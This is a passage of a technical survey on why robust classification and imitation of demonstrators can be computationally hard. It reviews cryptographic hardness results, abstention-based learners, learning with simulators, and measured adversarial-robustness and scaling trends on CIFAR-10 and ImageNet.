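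The mixture is efficient for some restricted classes. For example, there are about 1.3 million rules on 100 bits of the form "bit 3 is 1, or bit 20 is 0, or bit 71 is 1", with three different bits in each. A computer can keep a weight for each rule, and their majority vote mislabels at most 20 examples, even if an adversary chooses them. However, *Polynomial-Time Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) shows that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can generate valid new examples for every rule of this kind with a bounded number of mistakes.

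### Does human behaviour have a pseudorandom part?

One could reply that none of this matters for an imitator of people, because people cannot compute pseudorandom functions in their heads. The theory of universal extrapolation partly supports this reply. If M is a known efficient program and no efficient algorithm can extrapolate it, then one-way functions exist, and the function M uses to turn random bits into text yields one. A model of human behaviour that no efficient algorithm could extrapolate could therefore be used to build cryptography. That would be surprising, for much the same reason that Degwekar and colleagues would be surprised to get public-key cryptography from image classification.

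But people also use computers to sign documents, encrypt messages and generate one-time codes, and records of what they do contain the results. Liu and Pass list digital signatures and private-key encryption among the tools that exist if and only if one-way functions do. So if the barrier exists, people can also have tools that make them hard to imitate. An efficient imitator that could learn to sign new messages as its demonstrator does, just from seeing signed ones, could forge signatures, which secure signature schemes are designed to prevent. Kalavasis and colleagues use a signature scheme to construct a class from which no efficient algorithm can learn to generate new examples, although an efficient algorithm can always find a member that fits the labelled data.

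This counter-reply correctly shows that no efficient imitator can match the mixture on everything people do. This limitation is less worrying than it sounds, because the predicted failures are in the parts of behaviour that depend on a key, and developers can often supply the missing part by letting the imitator use the same software as the demonstrator.

Even without the software, the imitator can sometimes choose which errors to make. Suppose an official releases money only when an order carries a valid code, computed with a key that the official shares with the bank. An efficient imitator without the key cannot distinguish valid codes on new orders from random strings. If it refuses every order, its only errors are on genuine orders. It still does much worse than the mixture, but a forger cannot exploit those errors.

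It is less clear whether people are hard to imitate for reasons unrelated to cryptographic keys. Vardi's result on decision trees shows that a function can be hard to learn without looking like cryptography, since a decision tree is just a series of yes-or-no questions, much like an office procedure. However, the proof requires a specially constructed distribution of inputs as well as the LWE assumption. There is no known reason to expect people's habits, combined with the situations they meet, to produce anything similar, but no proof rules it out.

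## Weaker demands that efficient learners can meet

The barriers to robust learning and to imitation arise when a learner must withstand attackers with unlimited computing power, handle any sequence of inputs, answer every input, and learn from final answers alone. Relaxing any one of these demands helps on some tasks, but no single relaxation removes every barrier.

### Attackers with limited computing power

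Robust error counts every harmful alteration, even one that would take too long to find in practice. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, count only the alterations that an efficient attacker can find.

They constructed a task in which this makes a large difference. They start with any classifier that is accurate on ordinary inputs but can be fooled by an attacker who changes a few bits. The new task attaches a digital signature to each input x, a short string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. Each input also contains its own public key, protected by an error-correcting code. If the signature is valid, the new classifier gives the old classifier's answer for x. Otherwise it reports tampering, which does not count as a mistake.

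An attacker can try three things.

- Change only the signature. This is harmless, because x stays the same.
- Change x and attach a valid signature for the new version. This takes few changes, because signatures are short, but it requires a forgery that no efficient attacker can produce.
- Replace the public key with one whose secret key the attacker knows. The error-correcting code means that this takes too many changes.

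An attacker with unlimited time can try every signature until one is valid. If the old classifier was wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs and had a robust error of 90%, the new one has an error of about 1% against efficient attackers and about 90% against unlimited ones. Garg and colleagues also built a task where the classifier must always answer. Its error is nearly zero against efficient attackers and about one half against unlimited ones.

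Garg and colleagues combined digital signatures with the hard tasks of Bubeck, Degwekar and their colleagues. In the resulting task, an unlimited attacker can fool any classifier that an efficient learner outputs, but protection against efficient attackers is possible. They also proved that if efficient and unlimited attackers differ in this way on a task whose inputs can be sampled efficiently, then some problems in NP are hard on average, so the difference would disappear if P equalled NP.

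The benefit of defending only against efficient attackers also disappears for some very common distributions. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, consider inputs with n independent coordinates, such as fair bits or Gaussian numbers. If a classifier has a constant error rate on such inputs, an efficient attack can find adversarial examples by changing on the order of √n coordinates. Earlier work had shown only that errors exist at roughly this distance from most inputs. The attack only needs to query the classifier. The theorem doesn't cover signed inputs because the signature depends on the rest of the input, so the coordinates aren't independent.

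Mahloujifar and Mahmoody found a similar attack on training data. An efficient attacker who replaces on the order of √m of the m training examples with other correctly labeled ones can make a chosen failure almost certain, if that failure already had a constant probability. With a million examples, that is on the order of a thousand replacements.

Signatures could help an imitator whose inputs come from known sources. If suppliers signed their invoices, the accountant's imitator could reject an invoice with a forged account number, whichever rule the accountant follows. But limiting the attacker doesn't make a hard function easier to learn. In the task with an exposed label, the attacker only needs to overwrite one bit, and the demonstrator with a secret key is hard to imitate even without an attacker.

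### Inputs from a process the learner can simulate

A Bayes mixture's mistake bound holds even for inputs designed to defeat it. Most inputs are not adversarial. For example, tomorrow's weather depends on today's, but no adversary chooses it. *Learning with Simulators* studies what a learner can achieve on sequences that are neither independent nor adversarial.

In this setting, a sequence of T inputs comes from a distribution P*, and the inputs may depend on each other in any way. The learner has a simulator, a program that produces sample sequences from a distribution P close to P*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how close they are, as the expected extra log loss, in bits, from predicting the inputs with P instead of P*. The learner predicts the label of each input in turn and sees the correct label after each prediction.

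If the correct labels come from a member of a class with VC dimension d, and the learner draws N sample sequences, its expected number of mistakes is at most on the order of

d·log T + d·T/N + d·KL + KL·T / log(1 + N/T)

With a perfect simulator, the KL divergence is zero, and T sample sequences are enough to reduce the mistake bound to order d·log T, about the same as for independent inputs. Ignoring constants, the bound is roughly 200 mistakes for d = 10 and a million inputs. For thresholds, it is roughly 20 mistakes over the same number of inputs, although an adversary who picks the inputs can force a mistake on every input.

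The learner works as follows.

1. It collects inputs from the simulated sequences.
2. It lists every way in which the class can label them. For 1,000 inputs and d = 2, there are at most 500,501.
3. For each labeling, it trains a classifier.
4. It gives each of these classifiers a weight, predicts by picking one at random according to the weights, and reduces the weights of those that turn out to be wrong.

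At least one classifier on the list is probably close to correct on the real sequence. The learner can therefore replace a possibly infinite class with this finite list and handle the classifiers on it much as a Bayes mixture handles its candidates.

If the simulator is imperfect, the last term of the bound can be very large. With a KL divergence of only one bit, a million inputs and 10^12 sample sequences, it is about 50,000 mistakes. Reducing it to 200 would take more than 2^5,000 sample sequences. No algorithm that can only draw complete sequences does much better for every class. Computing time is also a problem, because the number of labelings grows like the number of collected inputs raised to the power d. For 1,000 inputs and d = 10, it can reach about 3 × 10^23. *Learning with Simulators* proves that learners that rely on complete sequences and a procedure for fitting classifiers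 cannot avoid an exponential dependence on d, even if the simulator is perfect.

### One algorithm for every efficient process

A learner with no prior information about the process can use a universal simulator, which picks a program at random, favouring short ones, and runs it for a limited time. If a K-bit program generates the real process within the time limit, the universal simulator assigns any given sequence at least about 2^(−K)/K² times its probability under the real process.

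A single algorithm can therefore learn under every process that a computer can sample within a given polynomial time limit. Its expected number of mistakes is at most on the order of

d·log T + d·K²·2^K

For fixed d, the algorithm runs in polynomial time if it can call a procedure that finds a member of the class with no mistakes on given data. Since the second term of its mistake bound does not depend on T, the share of inputs with mistakes approaches zero, but this may take a very long time. With d = 1, the second term is already about 400 million for a 20-bit program and about 10^34 for a 100-bit program. Another version makes only on the order of d·log T + d·K mistakes, or about 1,200 for d = 10, K = 100 and a million inputs, but it takes time exponential in T.

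The theorem also requires the labeling function to be fixed before the sequence is drawn. For any one function, the learner's list contains a good approximation on nearly all sequences, but someone who saw the sequence first could choose a function that nothing on the list approximates well.

Blum's class shows why both the factor 2^K and this requirement matter. In this class, an adversary with a secret 128-bit seed can reduce every efficient learner to guessing, and an efficient program can generate the adversary's inputs. If the seed is fixed in advance, the program has to contain it, so K is at least about 128 and the bound is useless for any realistic number of inputs. If the program instead draws a random seed, it can be much shorter, but then the labels depend on the draw, which the theorem does not allow.

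It is reasonable to assume that a demonstrator's policy is fixed before the inputs arrive. The larger problem for imitation is the assumption that the whole input sequence is drawn before the first prediction. This excludes attackers who watch the imitator and adapt, as well as the everyday case where the imitator's own actions affect the inputs it receives later.

### Simulators that can continue a sequence

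Some simulators can also continue from a given beginning, for example a weather model that starts from today's weather or a language model that continues any text. A learner with such a conditional simulator can run in time polynomial in T and d if it has an efficient procedure for finding the member of the class that makes the fewest mistakes on given data.

The expected number of mistakes made by the learner with a conditional simulator exceeds that of the best member by at most on the order of √(d·T·(1 + KL)). For d = 10, T = 1,000,000 inputs and a perfect simulator, this is about 3,200. The learner that draws complete sequences makes only about 200 mistakes when some member is perfect, but takes far longer. The learner with a conditional simulator also works when no member is perfect. A learner that can draw only finitely many complete sequences can't do this in general, even for thresholds.

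Before each prediction, the learner simulates many possible futures and gives the future inputs random labels. It then tests how well the class can fit the past and each simulated future if the current label is 0 and if it is 1. The learner compares the two fits to set its probability of predicting 1. If the simulator is imperfect, long simulations drift from what will happen, so the learner looks ahead only to the end of a fixed period and then starts again.

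The universal simulator cannot be used in this way, because continuing its sequences is so close to universal extrapolation that it is infeasible if one-way functions exist. Efficient conditional simulators exist for more limited families of processes. In one example, each state of a system is an unknown matrix times the previous state, plus Gaussian noise. The simulator is a Bayes mixture over all such matrices, and a computer can efficiently sample continuations from it. An efficient learner can therefore use an exact Bayes mixture here, although the mixture is over processes that generate the inputs rather than over demonstrators.

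### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

If an attacker may submit any input, a learner that must always answer has no useful guarantee, because the attacker can find one input it gets wrong and submit it repeatedly. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) therefore lets the learner abstain. The paper sets no limit on how much the attacker changes an input, so it needs no perturbation map. As with moving-label error, the correct answer is the target function's answer on the altered input.

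The learner first trains a classifier h on n labeled examples. It then receives n unlabeled test inputs. An attacker who knows h may have replaced any number of them. The learner uses an algorithm called Rejectron to decide which ones to answer.

1. Look for another classifier c in the class that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
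2. If there is one, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and go back to step 1.
3. If there is none, answer the remaining inputs with h.

If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs it still answers, the target function would be such a c, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects fresh inputs from the same distribution.

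With high probability, the share of test inputs that it answers wrongly and the share of the original, unaltered inputs that it rejects are both at most about

√( 2d·log₂(2n) / n )

For d = 10 and a million examples, each share is at most about 2%. Reducing both to 1% takes about 4.6 million examples. Ordinary learning needs much less data because its error shrinks like d/n, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the slower square-root rate is unavoidable here. In a small experiment with handwritten letters, they trained on lower-case letters and then mixed in either capitals or attacker-chosen inputs. A simple variant of the algorithm rejected mostly the added inputs.

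In the invoice example, h might ignore changes of bank account while c checks for them, even though they agree on every training invoice. If 5% of a million new invoices have a changed account, Rejectron rejects all 50,000 of them. But if only one does, Rejectron may accept it, because one disagreement in a million is far below 2%. The learner also has to see a whole batch of inputs before it can classify or reject any of them.

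Computation is also an obstacle for Rejectron. Each round needs only one call to a procedure that finds the classifier with the fewest mistakes, but the call uses artificial data in which the test inputs have the opposite of h's labels. Usually no classifier fits these data perfectly, and finding the half-space with the fewest mistakes is then NP-hard.

Patel, Klivans and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, if the learner has to succeed on every distribution, accepting or rejecting a whole test set is no easier than accepting or rejecting individual inputs. Any efficient algorithm for the first task can be turned into one for the second, so hardness results for half-spaces apply to both. The hardness for half-spaces disappears if the learner may ask for the labels of inputs it chooses, although such queries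 were not enough for robustly learning conjunctions.

### Abstaining when inputs arrive one at a time

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for a batch. The learner receives T inputs one by one. Before each, an adversary decides whether it will be an ordinary input, drawn from a fixed distribution, or one that the adversary injects. Without knowing which it is, the learner predicts or abstains, and then sees the correct label. Mistakes count on every input, but abstentions count only on ordinary ones.

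For thresholds, a learner that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs can use a simple strategy. The labels seen so far confine the cut to a gap. When an input falls in the gap, it splits the gap in two, and the learner predicts the label that would place the cut in the part more likely to contain an ordinary input. If the prediction is wrong, the probability that an ordinary input falls in the gap drops by at least half. Once that probability is below one in a million, which takes at most 20 mistakes, the learner abstains on every input in the gap. In a million rounds, it makes at most 20 mistakes and, on average, at most one unnecessary abstention, however many inputs the adversary injects.

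For larger classes, the learner also tracks, for each k up to d, the probability that the remaining classifiers can label k random ordinary inputs in every possible way. Goel and colleagues handled one value of k at a time, with a total error of order d²·log T. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (November 2026) reduced this to order d·log T in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* by combining all the values of k in a single weighted sum. For d = 10 and a million inputs, their learner makes at most 480 mistakes and, on average, at most two unnecessary abstentions.

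The task is much harder when the learner does not know the distribution. Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that the total error is then at least of order √T for one class of VC dimension 1.

The construction divides a million inputs into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. Each block draws from its own set of 1,000 points, exactly one of which has label 1, and the learner cannot infer which one from earlier blocks. One block, chosen at random, contains the ordinary inputs. The adversary injects all the others, and the learner cannot tell them from the ordinary block. If the learner abstains, the chance that the input was ordinary is one in 1,000. If it predicts 0 on a point it has not seen before, the chance of a mistake is also about one in 1,000, as long as the point with label 1 has not yet come up. Either choice leads to a total error of order 1,000.

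*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension when the distribution is unknown. Later that year, Blanchard and colleagues found the best possible trade-off between mistakes and abstentions. The table gives orders of magnitude and omits logarithmic factors in the third row. The number α sets the balance between the two kinds of error.

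| Distribution of ordinary inputs | Date of result | Mistakes | Unnecessary abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 2023 | d²·log T | d |
| Known | November 2026 | d·log T | at most 2 |
| Unknown | February 2026 | T^(3α) | d²·T^(1−α) |
| Unknown | November 2026 | T^α | d·T^(1−α) |

For d = 1 and a million inputs, the best balance in the third row gives about 32,000 errors of each kind, compared with about 1,000 in the last row.

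When the distribution is unknown, the adversary can distort any average the learner computes, for instance by injecting many copies of one input, but it can't change the random order in which the ordinary inputs arrive. Blanchard and colleagues designed their learner so that in any history, only a few inputs would have caused an abstention if they had come last. As more ordinary inputs arrive, the latest one is less likely to be among those few.

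This argument works only if the adversary chooses its injections in advance. Against an adversary that reacts to what has happened so far, Blanchard and colleagues have similar bounds only for classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers. It is not known whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against such an adversary.

### What abstention does for computation

None of these general algorithms is efficient. Computing the weighted sum typically takes time exponential in d, and Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether efficient methods exist.

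For some classes, though, abstention removes a computational barrier. Suppose all the inputs belong to leaves of the secret tree in Blum's class. The learner computes the labels of leaves to the right of the leftmost one it has seen, and abstains on leaves further to the left. It never makes a mistake, even if an adversary presents the leaves from right to left. The learner abstains on an ordinary input only if that input is further left than every earlier one, which happens about 14 times on average in a million random inputs.

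Abstention does not help with the demonstrator who answers random inputs using a secret key. These inputs are all ordinary, so an efficient learner must guess or abstain on nearly all of them, and both count as errors.

The bounds also don't penalize abstention on injected inputs. If a person has to handle each of these cases, as with the imitator that asks its demonstrator, an attacker can keep that person busy indefinitely. The person doesn't have to supply the right answer every time, however. Blanchard and colleagues prove nearly the same bounds for a learner that sees the correct label only when it predicts, again provided that the adversary chose its injections in advance.

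### Seeing the demonstrator's intermediate steps

The keyed demonstrator is hard to imitate because the imitator sees only the final bit of a long calculation. Suppose the demonstrator uses AES, a standard encryption method, whose first step flips each input bit where the key has a 1. If the demonstrator writes down the result of this step, an efficient imitator can compare it with the input to find the key. After a single example, it can then answer every later input correctly, including those an adversary picks.

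*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies a general version of this idea that models chain of thought, the text a language model writes before its answer. A fixed rule f reads the text so far and produces the next bit. The demonstrator applies f repeatedly, and the last bit is the answer.

A learner that sees only the answers has to work out the combined effect of all the steps. If it sees every bit, each step gives it a separate example of f that pairs the text so far with the next bit. The whole task is then easy if fitting f to such examples is easy.

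For instance, f might output 1 whenever a weighted sum of the last d bits is at least zero. Each step is then a linear classifier, which standard methods can fit efficiently. But many such steps in a row can compute complicated functions, and under cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can learn them from the answers alone. A learner with unlimited time can, and for an error of ε it needs only on the order of d²/ε examples, or about a million for d = 100 and an error of 1%.

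### When demonstrators work in different ways

Training data often come from many people or programs that reach the same answers in different ways. MathInstruct, a collection of mathematics problems with worked solutions, combines 13 smaller sets. Some contain solutions written in words, and others contain solutions written as computer programs.

Joshi and colleagues consider two demonstrators who agree on every answer but follow different rules. Either one's full solutions to random questions would be enough for efficient learning. If each demonstrator instead solves only some of the questions, and every solution is labeled with its author, the learner can fit one predictor to each demonstrator's solutions. But each predictor is reliable only on the kind of question its demonstrator solved, and the learner isn't told which demonstrator would have solved a new question.

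This can bring the original hardness back. Joshi and colleagues proved that for the rule with weighted sums, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed error rate below one half, assuming certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. The proof divides the questions between the demonstrators in a way that is hard to learn. If an efficient learner could predict who would solve a given question, it could pick the right predictor, and the problem would no longer be hard.

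Learning can also be hard if solutions from different demonstrators are mixed together without identifying who wrote each one. Even a very large collection may then be useless to an efficient learner, although a small sample from a single demonstrator would be enough. This gives a theoretical reason why developers commonly filter worked solutions and rewrite them in a uniform style before training on them.

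Joshi and colleagues describe two other ways around the problem. If the learner knows who wrote each solution, it can give one solution from each predictor, and at least one of them is probably right. This is useful if someone can recognize the right one. Alternatively, the learner can choose which questions to ask each demonstrator as it learns. An efficient algorithm can then reach any desired error, and the number of solutions it needs from each demonstrator does not depend on the target error.

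These guarantees apply to random questions from the same distribution as the training data, so an adversary may still find questions on which the imitator fails. The guarantees also require demonstrators to reveal the steps that actually produce their answers. Devices that sign documents are built to keep those steps secret, and people cannot write down most of what happens in their heads when they recognize a face.

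## What measurements on trained networks show about the barriers

The four explanations of adversarial vulnerability predict different results when developers train networks on more data, with more computation or by new methods.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| No robust classifier exists | Accuracy under attack levels off below 100%, for people as well as networks |
| Too little data | Robust accuracy is high on training inputs and low on test inputs, and the gap closes as data are added |
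| Intractable computation | Robust test accuracy levels off, and neither more data nor any feasible amount of training raises it |
| A missing algorithm | New methods bring sudden gains from the same data |

A gap between training and test accuracy is, by itself, weak evidence of a shortage of data. In the task with an encoded pseudorandom function, a learner can store its training examples and assign each one's label to every input within 1,000 flips of it. The learner then makes no robust errors on the training set but still has to guess on fresh inputs, and no feasible number of examples would close that gap.

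### A network that fitted its training set under attack

The main experimental evidence for the data explanation in 2018 was a gap between accuracy under attack on training images and on test images. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a large network on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and it learned to classify nearly all of them correctly even under attack. On the test images, it was right about 87% of the time without an attack but only 47% with one, which was then the best published accuracy under attack. They suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard network robustly.

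They also trained networks on random subsets of several datasets. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped rising well before robust accuracy did, as one would expect if robustness needs more data. MNIST was much easier, and adversarial training reached about 90% robust accuracy there, with similar results on training and test images. Rounding each pixel to black or white, the remedy from the Bernoulli model, with no other change to the network, came close to the best robust accuracy of the time against perturbations of up to 0.1 of the pixel range.

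Two years later, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter found that too much adversarial training can be harmful. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes robust overfitting as a drop in robust accuracy on test images during training, even though the training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy holds steady. Ordinary image networks rarely overfit this badly.

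A simple remedy is to stop training early. Developers set aside some training images, measure robust accuracy on them after each pass through the data, and keep the best version of the network. With early stopping, the network of Rice, Wong and Kolter reaches 53.42% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in a standard test, compared with 44.04% for a narrower network from 2018. TRADES, a 2019 method that adds a penalty for answers that change under attack, reaches 53.08%. So some of the shortfall in robust accuracy that seemed to come from too little data came from training too long.

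### Robust accuracy since 2018

These figures come from RobustBench, a public listing of robust image classifiers. It tests each network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and records a lower figure if a stronger attack finds more errors. The table lists leading entries for CIFAR-10 when an attack may change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

| Year | Images added to the original 50,000 | Robust accuracy |
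|---|---|---|
| 2018 | None | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 500,000 unlabelled photographs | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Further photographs | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic images | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 73.71% |

The 2019 entry is the network of Carmon and colleagues, who measured 62.5% robust accuracy with the strongest attack they tried. AutoAttack later lowered the measured accuracy of the same network by three points.

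Apparent breakthroughs can disappear under stronger attacks. MeanSparse, an add-on for networks that are already trained, seemed to raise the 2024 record for robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack adapted to the add-on then reduced the figure to 73.10%, slightly below that of the same network without it. A sudden gain is therefore evidence of a better algorithm only if it survives serious attempts to break it.

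Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* that the newest network in the listing still dated from 2024. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best entry has a robust accuracy of 62.12% against changes of up to 4/255. It also uses MeanSparse, so that figure may be too high. On CIFAR-100, which has pictures like CIFAR-10's but ten times as many classes, the RobustBench record is only 42.66%.

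The RobustBench listing omits some results. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, using a transformer instead of the convolutional networks that had led until then. RobustBench also excludes defences that rely on randomness or run an optimization for each input, because attacks tailored to them often succeed.

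Robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images, a measure called clean accuracy. Bunzel compared 184 robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust networks' clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10, 8.5 lower on ImageNet and 17.5 lower on CIFAR-100. Some of this loss is avoidable. One RobustBench entry that combines an ordinary network with a robust one has a clean accuracy of 95.19% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 69.71%.

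### Synthetic images made from the same photographs

Most of the progress since 2021 has involved training on synthetic images. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, learns from the original photographs and then produces millions of similar labeled images. Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images in the training data and kept everything else the same.

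| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

(They used a single, cheaper attack here, which typically gives results about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack.)

Wu and colleagues even stopped holding back images for early stopping and used the last version of each network. Although these results look like what the data explanation predicts, the diffusion model behind the synthetic images learned from no additional real data, according to Huang and colleagues. The images are therefore a product of the 50,000 photographs, the design of the diffusion model and random numbers. A learner with unlimited computing time could have obtained any information they contain about the task from the photographs and that design.

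The network trained only on photographs had thus left a great deal of information unused. Its 17-point gain from synthetic images suggests that the obstacle was a missing algorithm rather than a shortage of data in the sense of the sample-complexity theorems. Generating images puts knowledge about pictures into the training procedure. The best RobustBench entry without extra or synthetic images has a robust accuracy of only 58.09%, so other changes to training have not produced the same improvement.

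Huang and colleagues trained classifiers on attacked images while rewarding them for having internal features similar to those a diffusion model computes from a noisy copy of the original image. This improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, even when the training data already included synthetic images. On CIFAR-10, the same diffusion model supplied both the synthetic images and the features. A simple classifier built on the diffusion features alone withstood small alterations better than an ordinary network, but it still needed adversarial training to be competitive.

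### How far scaling can go

If developers scale up current methods without changing them, robust accuracy should keep rising, but slowly. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that more computation improves adversarial training less than it improves standard training. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* looked at computation and data separately.

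That 2024 paper measured certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly under every allowed alteration. Longer training on a fixed set of images soon stopped improving this accuracy. Adding more images kept improving it, but by less and less unless the network also grew.

The most detailed forecast is by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven generators of very different quality. They then fitted the formula

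loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The loss combines performance on clean and attacked test images. E is the part that remains however large N and D become, and it depends on the quality of the images.

According to the formula, the 2023 record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same computation, a network less than a third of its size, trained on more images, reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the record holder. Using more computation then produced the 73.71% record.

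Its long-range forecast is much less encouraging. With one of the better generators, the predicted loss is 0.61 after 10^25 arithmetic operations, nearly ten thousand times what the record network used. The predicted floor E is 0.56, so unlimited scaling would reduce the loss by only another 0.05. Perfect synthetic images would lower the floor to 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching that accuracy would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

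These numbers extrapolate far beyond any network trained so far and assume one type of network and one training method. Wu and colleagues' transformer already exceeds the record set with the help of the formula. Its robust accuracy rose from 72.17% to 74.97% when they trained it five times as long.

Model size seems to matter more than the amount of training data for milder disturbances. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 vision models on tests such as random noise, added shapes and corrupted images. Ten times as much training data lowered the rate of successful attacks by about 3 percentage points, and ten times as many parameters lowered it by about 13. These tests do not search for the worst alteration of each image, so the results are weak evidence about robust error as defined here.

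### Images that no longer match their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the ceiling near 90% on accuracy under attack to altered images that people also misclassify, a simpler explanation than intractable computation. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to classify the altered versions of those images. The people were right on about 64% of them on average, 25 percentage points below their accuracy on the originals.

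The team judged 727 of the altered images invalid because they no longer recognizably showed an object of the labelled class. On 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for instance because a horse now looked like something else. If people classified all the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

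The usual radius of 8/255 is large enough to change what some of these small images show. The fixed-label definition still counts the original label as correct, so a classifier that sees as people do cannot be robust on such images. This part of the gap exists because there is no suitable robust classifier.

The 727 invalid images explain only part of the gap between the network and people. Without them, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%, compared with an estimated 96.46% for people, which leaves a difference of about 17 points to explain. The estimate for people is rough because it comes from three researchers who knew the project, and because the attack targeted the network. Their robust accuracy could be lower against an attack designed for people.

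### The law of robustness

Another possible cause is that the networks are too small. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that fitting noisy data with a smooth function takes far more parameters than fitting the data without requiring smoothness. Suppose that inputs have d coordinates and a typical length of 1, and that the labels are partly random. A function has smoothness constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance the input moves, so a small L means that slight changes to the input have little effect on the output.

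The idea of the proof, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, is a count.

1. For many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function is nearly constant. The probability that its output on a random input is far from its average is about e^(−d/L²).
2. To fit n partly random labels, the output must be far from its average on a large share of the n inputs. For any one function, the probability of this is about e^(−nd/L²).
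3. A network with p parameters can represent about e^p substantially different functions. For one of them to fit the data, p must be at least about nd/L².

Rearranging gives

L ≥ √(nd/p)

About n parameters are enough to fit the labels of n training examples, but keeping the network's Lipschitz constant L fixed takes about nd parameters, where d is the input dimension. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so the two counts are about 50,000 and 154 million.

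The second number is not a reliable threshold for real networks. Photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values, their labels contain little noise, and the theorem leaves out constants. In Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments, the network that beat the 2023 record holder had 79 million parameters, while the record holder had 267 million.

The law also concerns only the fit to the training data. A network can fit that data smoothly and still fail on fresh inputs, as the 2018 network did despite classifying its training images correctly under attack. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite 2026 work by More and colleagues that connects the law to robust generalization. They suggest that a vote of many networks might provide extra capacity much as a single larger network does, but nobody has shown that the two are equivalent or tested bagging as a remedy for robust overfitting.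 A network d times larger takes only polynomially more computation, so the law is not a computational barrier in the theorists' sense.

### Why no curve can settle the computational question

A plateau in one family of methods does not establish a computational barrier, because a barrier rules out every efficient algorithm. For example, we could replace the pseudorandom function in the task with the exposed label by a parity function of a secret subset of the 128 bits. Standard gradient training fails to learn such functions when the subset is large, so adversarial training would stay at about 50% robust accuracy however much data and computing power it had. That plateau would look just like a computational barrier, but the task would have none, because a learner that decodes each input and solves linear equations finds the subset from about 140 examples in a fraction of a second.

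A curve that keeps rising is also weak evidence against a barrier. The hardness theorems describe how the required computation or data grows with the size of the problem, while CIFAR-10 has one fixed size. They also concern a target, such as a robust error of 1%, that may lie far beyond the measured part of the curve. A rise may also come from weak attacks, as with MeanSparse.

Even the forecast of 10^30 operations is not a barrier in this sense. If the loss above the floor falls as the inverse tenth root of the computation, halving that excess loss takes 1,024 times as much computation, and halving it three times takes about a billion times as much. No developer could pay for that, but the computation still grows polynomially with the accuracy, so theorists would call the method efficient.

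An algorithm that matched human performance on CIFAR-10 would prove that this task is feasible at that level of error, but the cryptographic tasks would remain as hard as before. Proving that image classification is hard would require showing that an efficient robust classifier for natural images could be used to solve a problem already believed to be intractable, which accuracy measurements cannot show.
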